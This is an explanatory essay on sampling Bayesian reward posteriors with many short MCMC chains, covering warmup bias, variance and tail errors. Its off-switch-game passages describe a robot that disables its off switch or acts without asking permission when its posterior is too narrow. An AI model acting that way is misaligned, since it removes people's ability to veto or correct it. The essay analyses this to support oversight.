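# Can many short MCMC chains be trusted to sample posteriors over human preferences?

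## What is being sampled when a machine learns human preferences?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from their choices, corrections or demonstrations, so that programmers don't have to specify the goal by hand. The machine usually infers a reward function, which scores each outcome or behaviour by how much a person wants it. Because people supply little evidence, and that evidence is noisy, many reward functions fit the same record of choices. A Bayesian learner uses the data to assign each one a probability, and the resulting distribution is the reward posterior.

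Nobody can compute that distribution exactly except in very simple cases, so the standard approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC algorithms generate a sequence of random draws, called a chain, each based on the one before, so that the distribution of the draws approaches the posterior. Statisticians have traditionally run four to eight long chains. A graphics processor can run thousands at once, which makes it tempting to keep each one very short.

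### Two weights and two choices

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Strip their task down to two features of a movement: how upright the cup stays, and how far the arm keeps from a laptop. The reward is a weighted sum,

R(movement) = w₁ × uprightness + w₂ × distance,

and the two weights are all that the robot does not know. A person watches pairs of movements and picks one from each pair. In the first pair, movement A keeps the cup 2 units more upright than movement B but passes 1 unit nearer the laptop, and the person picks A. In the second, movement C is 1 unit less upright than D but stays 2 units further from the laptop, and the person picks C. Apparently the person cares about both things, or else chose carelessly once.

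To learn from this the robot needs a model of how wants turn into choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)] / τ)).

Only the difference in reward matters. If the two rewards are equal the probability is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. The parameter τ, the temperature, sets how noisy the person is. Take a reward difference of 0.5. At τ = 1 the person picks the better option 62% of the time, at τ = 0.1 more than 99% of the time, and at τ = 10 about 51% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. (Many papers write the inverse temperature, β = 1/τ, instead.)

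Choices alone cannot determine both the temperature τ and the scale of the weights, because doubling w₁, w₂ and τ together leaves every choice probability unchanged. The modeller therefore has to fix the scale by convention. Merker and colleagues restrict the weight vector to a length of at most one. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about each of up to 29 measured qualities of a generated text. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and learn τ separately. Learning τ matters because, with their scaling of the features, fixing it at 1 would keep every choice probability between 0.27 and 0.73, however decided the user was.

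If the choices are independent once the weights are known, the probability of the whole record is a product with one factor per choice. This is the likelihood. For the two choices above, with τ = 1 and σ(x) as shorthand for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

L(w) = σ(2w₁ − w₂) × σ(−w₁ + 2w₂).

The robot also needs a prior, a distribution over the weights before it sees any choices. Here the prior is an independent bell curve for each weight, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the joint prior is proportional to exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. After the two answers, each weight has a posterior mean of about 0.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.79, a modest change from the prior.

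### When the evidence is a demonstration

Instead of asking, the robot can watch someone do the task. Inferring a posterior over reward functions from such behaviour is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2007. A demonstration is a list of situations s and of the actions a that the demonstrator took in them, and each action contributes a factor

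P(a in s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b that were open at that point and α is an inverse temperature. This looks like Bradley–Terry with more than two options. The trouble is in the exponent. Q(s, a) is the optimal action value: the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the demonstrator can expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible ever after. For a finished movement one can add up the reward directly. For Q one has to know what the best continuation would be, and that means solving a planning problem afresh for every reward function under consideration.

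An MCMC algorithm considers a new reward function at every step, so it may have to repeat the planning thousands of times (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by storing the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) for the current reward and updating it after each small change, which helps in small worlds. In tasks where the machine sees only images, learning the optimal action values for one reward function can take hours or days. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, switch to comparisons for this reason. Given a ranking of recorded demonstrations, the Bradley–Terry likelihood needs only the sum of the rewards along each recording and no planning. The time each step takes matters a good deal for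 short chains because it limits how many early steps can be discarded.

### Why keep more than the best guess?

Much preference learning does no such thing. The usual recipe, which *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) sets out, is to adjust a single reward function until its Bradley–Terry predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. And if the machine simply has to act, with no prospect of learning more, one reward function really is enough. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy which is best for the mean of the posterior also minimises the expected loss over the whole posterior. (It has to be the mean, though, and the mean is itself an average over the posterior, which they estimate by sampling.)

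Bayesian methods also don't reliably improve behaviour. Shen and colleagues used the posterior mean of the weights to build personalised language models. On radiology summaries, with 100 choices from each simulated user, the outputs won only 28.4% of decided comparisons against those from a maximum-likelihood fit of the same choice model.

The case for the distribution rests on other uses, such as choosing the next question. Merker and colleagues use posterior draws to pick the pair of movements whose comparison carries the most information about the weights. Suppose the person would pick movement A with probability 0.95 under half of the draws and 0.05 under the other half. Averaged over the draws, both answers are equally likely, and hearing one gives about 0.71 bits of information because it is strong evidence against half of the draws. If the probability is instead 0.5 under every draw,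 both answers are still equally likely, but hearing one gives no information about the weights. A single best guess of the weights cannot distinguish a question that the robot is unsure about from one that the person is indifferent about.

Brown and colleagues want the posterior for a different purpose, to bound the risk of a policy. They look for a level of performance that the policy will reach with, say, 95% probability under the person's true, unknown reward. To estimate it, one can compute the policy's value under each posterior draw and take the level that 95% of the draws exceed. That level depends on the lower tail of the distribution of values, so a sample that gets the centre right but the tail wrong is no use for this purpose.

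A robot also needs the whole distribution, not just its mean, to work out the value of deferring to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person veto it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 8 on average if the person knows which case holds and vetoes only the bad one. If the robot replaces the distribution with its mean of 4, it calculates no advantage from asking. The paper proves that, with a rational person, asking is never worse than the better of the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

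Human mistakes weaken this result. A robot that is certain of the reward does best to defer only if the person never errs, and the paper's example of a case where it should not defer is a driverless car with a toddler on board. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rework the game with a robot that learns a person's tastes from pairwise choices, such as between risottos with different amounts of butter. They too find that the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. A machine whose reward posterior is too wide or too narrow will therefore ask the person too often or too seldom.

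### How a chain draws from the posterior

Likelihood times prior gives the posterior only up to a constant. Finding that constant requires adding up the product over all possible values of the weights. With two weights, a computer can approximate the total on a fine grid. With twenty unconstrained weights and ten grid values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ points, and if the evidence is a demonstration, evaluating each point requires solving a planning problem. MCMC doesn't need the total because it uses only the ratio of the posterior density at two points, and the constant cancels from that ratio.

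The oldest MCMC method is the Metropolis algorithm. Suppose the chain is at w = (0.5, 0.5), which puts equal weight on both features, and the algorithm proposes a random jump to (1, 0), where only uprightness counts.

| Weights | Prior factor | First choice | Second choice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.779 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.302 |
| (1, 0) | 0.607 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.144 |

The new point explains the first choice better and the second much worse, and the ratio of the products is 0.144 / 0.302, or about 0.48. The chain would always move if the ratio were 1 or more, but here it moves with probability 0.48. To decide, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.30, for example, the chain moves to (1, 0). If it is 0.80, the chain stays at (0.5, 0.5) and records that point a second time. These repeats give the more probable point its larger share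 of the draws.

To see why the shares come out right, suppose that many chains already follow the posterior, with 302 near the first point for every 144 near the second. The algorithm accepts 48% of the jumps it proposes from the first point to the second, or 144 out of 302, and all 144 in the other direction. Equal numbers move each way, so the distribution stays the same. This assumes that the algorithm proposes jumps in both directions equally often. When it doesn't, the Metropolis–Hastings version corrects the ratio, and *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (2026) gives that version step by step. The argument also assumes that the chains already follow the posterior. If they start from a different distribution, they approach the posterior only gradually, over many steps.

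Random jumps make the drift slow. The algorithm rejects most large jumps, and small ones make each draw nearly a copy of the last. The problem is worse in many dimensions, because almost every direction leads out of the region that holds most of the probability. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) calls this guess-and-check strategy "doomed to fail" in high-dimensional spaces.

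Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the logarithm of the posterior, which points in the direction where that logarithm rises fastest. At (1, 0) in the example, the gradient is about (−1.5, 1.3). It points toward less weight on uprightness and more on distance, mostly because the current weights explain the second choice badly. The algorithm treats the current point as a ball on a landscape where probable regions lie low, pushes it in a random direction, and follows it as it rolls. *Running Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Modern Hardware and Software* (Sountsov, Carroll and Hoffman, 2024) includes a short program in which each small step changes the ball's momentum by half a step's worth of gradient, moves the ball, and then changes the momentum by another half.

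After a set number of these steps, the algorithm accepts or rejects the end point using a test like the one above, but with the ball's energy in place of the density alone. The energy is half the squared momentum minus the log of the posterior. A perfect simulation would conserve this energy, and the end point would always be accepted. The test corrects for the error that comes from taking steps of finite size.

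Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can propose points that are far from the current one and still have a good chance of acceptance. It needs a gradient at every small step, and the size and number of the steps must be tuned, along with a matrix that rescales the dimensions. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) lists this tuning among the method's practical difficulties. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a popular variant that Shen and colleagues use, sets the number of steps automatically. The gradient takes little computation when the data are comparisons, but with demonstrations it would require differentiating through the planning problem, unless one rearranges the calculation as Bajgar and colleagues do.

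### Warmup, sampling and two kinds of error

A chain's first point comes from a starting distribution, which may be the prior or a crude approximation to the posterior, and the early draws reflect that choice more than the person's preferences. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, therefore divide a run into two phases. During warmup, the chain moves towards the posterior while the algorithm tunes itself, and the user discards the draws. The tuning is then fixed for the sampling phase, and the user keeps the draws from it. Stan, a widely used statistics program, runs 1,000 iterations of each phase by default.

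Warmup mainly reduces bias, and sampling mainly reduces variance. If we repeated the whole computation many times with fresh random numbers, our estimates of the posterior mean of w₁, which is 0.43, would scatter. The variance measures how widely they scatter, and the bias is the distance from their centre to 0.43. If every chain starts at w₁ = 3 and the warmup is too short, the estimates might cluster tightly around 0.9, with hardly any variance but a large bias.

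Successive draws in a chain resemble one another, so a thousand of them usually carry less information than a thousand independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws from the posterior that would give an average with the same variance. In a model of an influenza outbreak that Margossian and Gelman fit five times, 4,000 draws had an effective sample size between about 2,450 and 2,800, and 40 draws had one of about 20. The Monte Carlo standard error, which is the typical random error of the average, equals the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. With an effective sample size of 100, it is a tenth of the posterior standard deviation, or 0.08 for w₁. Another digit of precision requires an effective sample size of 10,000. Effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same draws can estimate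 the mean of a weight well and its 5th percentile poorly.

A short sampling phase is appealing in large part because a rough answer is often enough. Margossian and Gelman judge that the 40 draws gave as much medical insight into recovery times as the 4,000 did. Similarly, knowing the mean of w₁ to three decimals is of little use when the person's choices leave w₁ itself uncertain by 0.79 either way.

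Warmup is harder to shorten. Sountsov and colleagues note that, for well-behaved chains, the bias shrinks exponentially with the length of the warmup, while the variance falls only in proportion to the effective sample size, so the bias is usually the smaller problem in a long run. That can't be assumed in a short run. The effective sample size is only meaningful if the chain has already reached the posterior, and it can be high even when the draws sit around 0.9. Software can estimate the variance from the draws, but Margossian and Gelman write that no good estimator exists for the bias.

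## Why does averaging over chains remove variance but not bias?

Suppose M chains run independently with the same length of warmup, and each contributes one draw of a reward weight. The draws then all come from the same distribution, that of the weight after warmup, with mean m and variance v. The user wants the posterior mean, μ, so the bias is m − μ.

The average of the M draws is also centred on m, however large M is. Its variance, though, is v/M, because the variances of independent draws add up to Mv, and dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M². To get the total error, split it into two parts:

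average − μ = (average − m) + (m − μ).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The first part is zero on average and the second is a constant, so the cross term is zero on average too. This leaves

expected squared error = (m − μ)² + v / M.

The number of chains appears only in the second term. If each chain contributes several draws, the formula still holds, with m and v as the mean and variance of one chain's average. Margossian and Gelman point out that a central limit theorem applies across the chains, so with many of them the overall average follows a bell curve centred on m, whose width the user can estimate.

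*Motivating unbiased MCMC*, an online explainer, illustrates this with 5,000 chains started together and a target made of two bell curves centred at −3 and 3. It plots a histogram of the chains' positions at each of 75 steps. With this many chains, each histogram is a fairly accurate picture of the distribution of a chain's position at that step. More chains would make the early histograms smoother but no closer to the target.

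### Why run short chains at all?

Short chains are only worth considering because the bias of a well-behaved chain shrinks exponentially during warmup. The formal version of this property, geometric ergodicity, is that

|E[f(zₙ) | z₀] − E f| ≤ b(z₀) λⁿ, with λ between 0 and 1.

Here z₀ is the starting point, zₙ is the chain's position after n iterations, and f is the quantity of interest, such as one reward weight. The left-hand side is the size of the bias for a chain that starts at z₀. The factor b(z₀) depends on the starting point because some are worse than others, and averaging it over the starting distribution gives a bound on the overall bias. With λ = 0.8, twenty iterations shrink the bound to about a hundredth, and twenty more shrink it by the same factor again. A slower chain with λ = 0.99 needs about 440 iterations to shrink the bound to a hundredth.

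By contrast, a single chain has to run 10,000 times as long to reduce random error to a hundredth. According to the lecture notes *Bayesian Modeling and Markov chain Monte Carlo on Modern Hardware* (Margossian, 2026), many short chains are appealing because the number of chains reduces the variance, so the squared error can fall exponentially with the length of the warmup instead of inversely with the length of the chain. One draw from each of 100 warm chains gives an effective sample size of 100 for every quantity, so there is no need to work out how long to sample for the slowest one.

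The drawback is that each chain needs its own warmup. Four chains that each run 1,000 warmup and 1,000 sampling iterations use 8,000 iterations in total and produce 4,000 draws. Getting one draw from each of 4,000 chains instead takes about 4 million iterations, nearly all of them warmup. That is about 500 times the work on a single processor, but if all the chains can run in parallel, they finish after 1,001 iterations instead of 2,000.

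### What the hardware changed

Processors used to get faster mainly through higher clock rates. Sountsov and colleagues recount that between about 2005 and 2010, limits on power and heat pushed chip makers towards doing more operations in parallel, and graphics processors (GPUs) came into general use for numerical work. They timed 64 chains of 1,000 iterations each on a logistic regression with 24 features and 1,000 credit records. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 27 seconds on a 28-core conventional processor and 2.4 seconds on a GPU, excluding the time they spent tuning it by hand.

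That timing is relevant to preference learning because the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted-sum reward is a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two options.

A GPU works best when all its cores perform the same operation on different numbers. The No-U-Turn Sampler is poorly suited to this because the number of small steps varies between chains, and the others have to wait for the longest. Margossian's notes describe a similar problem with models that require solving a differential equation, when the solver takes more steps for some inputs than for others. A planning algorithm that iterates until its values settle would presumably cause the same delays, so reward posteriors from demonstrations probably gain less from GPUs than those from comparisons.

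*Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) measured what many chains can achieve under good conditions. It used a version of the Rosenbrock distribution, a standard test case with two coordinates. The first follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second depends on the square of the first, so the probability lies along a curve. The goal was to estimate the mean of the first coordinate with a squared error below 0.01, which is what 100 independent draws would give. After 200 iterations of warmup, 4 chains needed another 200 to 400 iterations each, while 512 chains needed only one each. Because draws within a chain are correlated, the 4 chains needed 800 to 1,600 draws in total to match 100 independent ones. The 512 chains had five times as many draws as they needed after one iteration.

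The numbers differ in the paper's journal version, where Margossian and colleagues use 100 warmup iterations and the 4 chains need 600 to 700 sampling iterations, while the 512 chains still need only one. Running the 512 chains took 3.07 seconds on a GPU, against 2.42 seconds for the 4 chains, so 128 times as many chains took about a quarter longer.

The chains in this experiment had warmed up. In trials, a warmup longer than 200 iterations didn't improve the estimate, which was easy to check because the true mean was known to be zero. Someone sampling a reward posterior doesn't know the true mean, so they can't make this comparison. R-hat, the usual convergence check, stayed above its conventional threshold in this experiment even after 1,000 sampling iterations.

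### One long run or several?

Statisticians debated how to divide up their computing time long before they had GPUs. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued for a single long run, because one run is enough if it is long enough, and no number of runs that are too short supports a valid inference. Disagreement between runs does show that they are too short, but he wrote that "no comfort should be taken from the agreement of multiple runs."

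His example was the "witch's hat", a distribution with a broad flat brim and a narrow peak. The Gibbs sampler, an MCMC method that redraws one coordinate at a time, can jump from the brim to the peak only when all the other coordinates are already within the peak's range. The chance of that falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. Many short runs can therefore all miss the peak and give the same wrong answer.

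Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, argued instead against relying on a single run. They simulated the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, on a grid of 100 by 100 sites that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. One run of 2,000 steps started from random directions and another from perfect alignment. Both seemed to settle, but at different levels of agreement between neighbours. Only comparing the runs revealed that they had not converged. Gelman and Rubin recommended several independent runs from widely spread starting points, discarding the first half of each.

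Both sides held that disagreement between runs is a warning, and neither recommended averaging over large numbers of very short chains. They disagreed about whether a second and third run were worth the computing time. In practice the answer depends on the work, since very long runs are a poor use of time if the model will soon change. *A centipede many times over* (2010), a blog post replying to Geyer, grants that runs of weeks or months may suit some problems in genetics, but its author keeps adding and removing variables and is "never quite sure what model to fit".

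Rosenthal (2000), in *Parallel computing and Monte Carlo algorithms*, showed that averaging runs from C computers divides the variance by C but leaves the bias unchanged. He concluded that with many computers, a low bias matters more than a low variance. He also explained why older advice to worry little about warmup fails with many chains. If a chain of length n keeps all its draws, the early ones add a roughly fixed amount to the sum, so the bias in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Random error shrinks only as 1/√n, so in one long run it eventually becomes the larger error. With C chains, random error is proportional to 1/√(Cn), while the bias is still proportional to 1/n. Ignoring constants, the bias is then the larger error whenever there are more chains than draws per chain.

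One of Rosenthal's experiments shows how much a few early draws can matter. He used a chain in which each new point is half the old one plus random noise, with a standard normal distribution as its target, and estimated the mean of the squared values, whose true value is 1. Five computers produced 15.7 million draws in a minute, and the estimate was 1.0005. He had started every chain with an exact draw from the target, and remarked that starting at 1,000 could have seriously biased the result. With that start and no warmup, the estimate would have centred on about 1.11, a bias more than 200 times the random error. Discarding just the first 20 draws on each computer would have nearly eliminated that bias.

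### A bias of 0.15

A small example shows how a modest bias becomes a problem as chains are added. Let the posterior for a reward weight be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the chains start from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Each chain follows the Langevin diffusion, a continuous-time process that approximates several MCMC algorithms. It drifts towards 0 at a speed equal to its distance from 0, while random noise perturbs it. After time T, the chains have mean 3 exp(−T), and their standard deviation is still 1 because the noise exactly offsets the contraction in this example.

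At T = 3, the bias is 0.15. The user keeps one draw per chain, averages them, and reports the average plus or minus 1.96/√M as a 95% interval for the posterior mean. (For simplicity, the user knows that the standard deviation is 1.)

| Chains | Standard error | Typical error, including bias | How often the interval contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.522 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 68% |
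| 500 | 0.045 | 0.156 | 8% |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.151 | about once in a million runs |

The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) falls in every row, so adding chains never makes the estimate worse. But the typical error can't fall below 0.15, while the standard error keeps shrinking. With 2,048 chains, the user reports an interval of about ±0.04 around an estimate that is usually off by 0.15.

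How much more warmup would fix this? A reasonable target is a bias no larger than a tenth of the standard error, which keeps the interval's coverage at 94.9%. That requires

3 exp(−T) ≤ 1 / (10√M), or T ≥ ln(30√M).

T has to be at least 4.1 for 4 chains, 5.7 for 100 chains, and 7.2 for 2,048 chains. A million chains would need only 10.3. Quadrupling the number of chains adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the warmup.

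The number of iterations this takes depends on the sampler. Rosenthal's chain halves the bias at every step, so it needs 6 iterations for 4 chains and 11 for 2,048. A chain with λ = 0.99 needs about 410 for 4 chains and 720 for 2,048. The extra warmup is feasible in both cases, but choosing its length requires knowing λ and how far from the posterior the chains started, and in practice the user knows neither. A warmup that was adequate for 4 chains may be too short for 2,048, and the user can't tell from the standard error.

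### Large compared with what?

With 2,048 chains, a bias of 0.15 is nearly seven times the standard error but only 15% of the posterior standard deviation. Which comparison matters depends on what the user wants to know, and Margossian and Gelman distinguish two tasks that people often treat as one.

One task is to compute an expectation. In statistical physics, for instance, an average over the distribution can itself be a physical quantity. The only uncertainty in the answer then comes from the computation, so it makes sense to keep reducing that uncertainty. For this task, the interval in the last row of the table is wrong.

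The other task is to infer an unknown quantity, which is usually the goal in reward learning. The robot has to infer how much the person cares about keeping the cup upright, and the posterior mean is only one summary of the evidence in their choices. Suppose the robot uses the biased draws to form a 95% interval for the weight itself. The interval runs from −1.81 to 2.11 instead of from −1.96 to 1.96, and it contains 94.7% of the true posterior probability. This error is harmless however many chains are run. If the warmup had stopped at T = 1, the bias would have been 1.1 and the interval would have contained only 80%. For inference, then, the bias has to be small compared with the posterior's spread, which doesn't shrink as chains are added.

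Choices based on the posterior mean are also fairly robust to bias. If bias makes the robot prefer the worse of two movements, their true expected rewards differ by less than the bias in the estimated difference, so the expected reward it loses is no larger than that bias.

Brown and colleagues' risk bounds are more sensitive, because a small shift changes tail probabilities by a larger proportion. In the example, the true posterior gives a 5% chance that the weight is below −1.64, but the biased draws give 3.6%. A robot using the biased draws would underestimate that risk by more than a quarter.

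Biases can also add up across weights. Suppose a movement's reward is the sum of 25 independent weights, each with a bias of 0.15 posterior standard deviations. If the biases all point the same way, they add to 3.75, but the standard deviation of the sum is only 5 because independent uncertainties partly cancel. The movement's reward is then off by 0.75 of its own standard deviation, and a 95% interval for it contains only 88% of the posterior probability, even though every weight looks fine separately. Margossian and Gelman make a related point about Bayesian neural networks, where the accuracy of the predictions, or of decisions based on them, matters rather than the accuracy of individual weights. For a robot choosing between movements, the difference in reward between them is the corresponding quantity to check.

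## Does leftover warmup bias make the posterior too confident or too cautious?

In the example with a bias of 0.15, the draws had the right spread only because the chains started out exactly as spread out as the posterior. With any other start, an incomplete warmup distorts the spread of the draws as well as their centre. Margossian and Gelman give the exact result for the Langevin diffusion. Let the posterior be normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the starting distribution normal with mean μ₀ and standard deviation s₀. After time T, the draws are normal with

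mean = μ + (μ₀ − μ) exp(−T),

variance = s₀² exp(−2T) + s² (1 − exp(−2T)).

The variance of the draws is a weighted average of the starting variance s₀² and the posterior variance s², and the weight on the starting variance shrinks as the warmup goes on. Subtracting s² leaves (s₀² − s²) exp(−2T), which has the same sign for every warmup length T. So whenever the warmup stops, the draws are too spread out if the start is wider than the posterior and too concentrated if it is narrower.

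### One weight, two starts

Suppose the true posterior for the weight on keeping the cup upright is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The person almost certainly cares about uprightness, since the chance that the weight is negative is about 0.003%. (The figures for this weight, here and below, are the author's own calculations from the formula.)

One robot starts its chains from the prior, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and stops the warmup at T = 1. Another starts every chain at 3 and stops the warmup at T = 0.25.

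| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Weight below 0 | Weight above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.02 to 2.98 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Prior start, T = 1 | 1.26 | 0.87 | −0.44 to 2.97 | 7% | 2.3% |
| Start at 3, T = 0.25 | 2.78 | 0.31 | 2.16 to 3.39 | almost 0 | 24% |

With the prior start, about 7% of the draws have the wrong sign, more than 2,000 times the true figure. The draws' mean is too low and their spread is too large, and these errors compound in the lower tail. The low mean alone would give a wrong-sign probability of 0.6%, and the large spread alone would give 1.1%. The two errors happen to cancel in the upper tail, so the draws give the correct probability that the weight exceeds 3. It is therefore fair to call the draws too cautious as a whole, but not every probability computed from them is too cautious.

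When the chains start at 3, the 95% interval excludes the true posterior mean and contains only 37% of the true posterior probability. The draws are too concentrated overall, but they give weights above 3 ten times their true probability because the chains started there. Slightly more warmup, to about T = 0.36, would bring the true mean inside the interval.

A wide start doesn't always prevent overconfidence. If the chains start from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, which is twice as wide as the posterior, the draws' 95% interval at T = 1 runs from 3.8 to 6.1, far from the posterior mean of 2. The spread of the starts must be large enough relative to their distance from the true mean. Warmup shrinks both by the same factor, exp(−T), while the random noise adds spread and no bias, so the ratio of bias to spread can only fall. So in this Gaussian case, if the 95%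 interval of the starting distribution contains the true posterior mean, the 95% interval of the draws will contain it at every later time. Margossian and colleagues similarly find that, for convergence diagnostics, whether the starts are dispersed enough depends on the initial bias.

The prior usually passes this test. If the modeller's assumptions are right, the posterior mean falls outside the prior's 95% interval in fewer than one in twenty data sets.

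### What happens to the tails

Tail probabilities become accurate last. With the prior start, the wrong-sign probability is still 0.11% at T = 2. At T = 3, the mean is off by only 0.1 and the standard deviation by 0.01, but the wrong-sign probability is 0.01%, three times too high. A user who checks the mean and standard deviation would probably be satisfied by then, and for most purposes that would be reasonable.

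The two robots would report different risk bounds of the kind Brown and colleagues want, meaning a level that the weight exceeds with 95% probability. The true level is 1.18. Draws from chains started from the prior give −0.17, which is safe but so pessimistic that the robot might reject a good movement. Draws from chains started at 3 give 2.26, but the true chance that the weight exceeds 2.26 is only 30%.

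The direction of that last error depends on where the chains started. If they had all started at 1 instead, the bound would have been 0.71, which is too low and therefore safe. If they had all started at 2, the correct mean, the bound would have been 1.48, which the weight exceeds with probability 85% rather than 95%. So a narrow start gives an unsafe bound even when it is centred on the correct mean.

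Errors in the tail also change how often the robot asks for permission. In the off-switch game from earlier, an action is worth w to the person, where w is the uncertain weight. The person's veto helps only when w is negative, so asking is worth −w in those cases and 0 otherwise, averaged over the posterior. In this example, interrupting the person makes them worse off by 0.01 in the same units.

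Asking the person is worth less than 0.00001 under the true posterior, so the robot should act without asking. But when the robot uses draws from chains started at the prior, asking appears to be worth 0.028, so it interrupts the person unnecessarily.

The robot can make the opposite mistake when a person's tastes are less clear. If the posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the chance that the weight is negative is 16% and asking is worth 0.042, so the robot ought to ask. But if it starts every chain at 1.5 and stops at T = 0.25, the draws give a chance of about 0.002%. Asking then seems to be worth almost nothing, and the robot acts without permission. I think this is the worse mistake, because a needless question takes a moment of the person's attention, whereas here one action in six is unwelcome.

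### Where narrow starts come from

Gelman and Rubin wanted widely spread starting points. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo: Can We Trust the Third Significant Figure?* (Flegal, Haran and Jones, 2008) describes Gelman and Rubin's method, which is to estimate the peaks of the posterior and then draw starting points from a mixture of distributions centred on them. The paper adds that this can be difficult and that people often skip it. Margossian and Gelman recommend drawing starting points from the prior, which is simpler. The prior is usually more spread out than the posterior when the data are informative, and a well-constructed prior tends to rule out absurd values.

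Starting chains close to the posterior can make sampling faster. *Structured dispersion modelling for mortality data using a Conway--Maxwell--Poisson specification* (2026) starts its parameters near their maximum-likelihood values for this reason, and notes that the choice should matter little once the chains have converged. *Pathfinder* (2021), which uses a fast approximation to find starting points, accepts points that are less spread out than the posterior as long as they lie in its high-probability region, partly because more warmup will follow. Someone who runs very short chains may well use such starting points but skip the additional warmup.

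In value learning, the most obvious narrow start is the best-fit estimate. In *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) learn how much a user of a language model cares about attributes such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Before each new question, they start a Metropolis–Hastings chain at the most probable weights given the answers so far and discard the first 50,000 iterations, which is ample in all but extreme cases.

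A much shorter warmup could leave most chains at their starting point, the best-fit estimate. The algorithm proposes new weights uniformly at random from all the possibilities, so it rejects nearly every proposal once the posterior is concentrated. If the density at the best-fit point is 1,000 times the average density, a chain there has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting each proposal. After 100 iterations, about 90% of chains would not have moved, so keeping one draw from each of 2,000 chains would produce some 1,800 copies of the best-fit estimate. After 50,000 iterations, practically every chain would have moved.

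A pretrained reward model is another natural starting point, because training a neural network from scratch for every chain would take a lot of compute. Zhou and Biyik (2026) do something similar in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, though their own method doesn't use MCMC. They train one reward network on a small initial data set, then track a bell-shaped distribution over 200 directions of variation around it. That distribution has some spread from the outset, whereas chains that all started from the one trained network would have to generate all their spread during warmup.

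Zhou and Biyik's experiments also show why people might cut that warmup short. One of their comparison methods runs MCMC over the last layer of the network and needs more than a thousand steps after every new answer, or more than 60,000 steps for 60 questions.

In active learning, each round's chains can start from the previous round's draws, since one more answer usually changes the posterior only a little. If those draws represented the previous posterior well, they are a good start and typically a slightly wide one, because new answers tend to narrow the posterior. The start can be too narrow if every chain reuses the same draw or if the previous draws were already too narrow.

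Suppose all the chains start from one point in the first round, each round gives them T = 0.25 of warmup, and the posterior barely changes between rounds. If each chain continues from its own last position, the warmup accumulates, and the standard deviation of the draws rises from 63% of the correct value after the first round to 93% after the fourth. If all the chains instead restart from a single point each round, whether a saved draw or the latest best-fit estimate, it stays at 63%.

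Some researchers avoid the problem by not reusing draws. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) runs the sampler from scratch after every new demonstration, with 100 warmup steps followed by 200 draws, which takes about 20 seconds. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same with up to 1,000 draws. However, every round then depends on 100 warmup steps being enough.

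All these calculations assume a posterior with a single peak and, except for the one for Oh and colleagues' sampler, a single weight. With several weights, the draws can be too wide for one weight and too narrow for another, and the bias from a point start tends to last longest in directions that the data barely constrain. If the posterior has several peaks, a tight cluster of starts can leave every chain on the same peak.

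### Two ways to be confidently wrong

Many short chains could be "confidently wrong" in two ways. Their average could be precise but wrong, as already described, with a bias many times the Monte Carlo standard error. Or the sampled posterior could be too narrow, so that the robot underestimates its uncertainty about what the person wants.

Starting the chains from the prior gives draws that are too spread out, and their average is precise but wrong. With 2,048 chains stopped at T = 1, the user would report a posterior mean of about 1.26, give or take 0.04 (two standard errors), when the true mean is 2, which is 38 standard errors away. A robot that used the same draws to decide whether to ask permission would still be too cautious, because the draws overstate the uncertainty.

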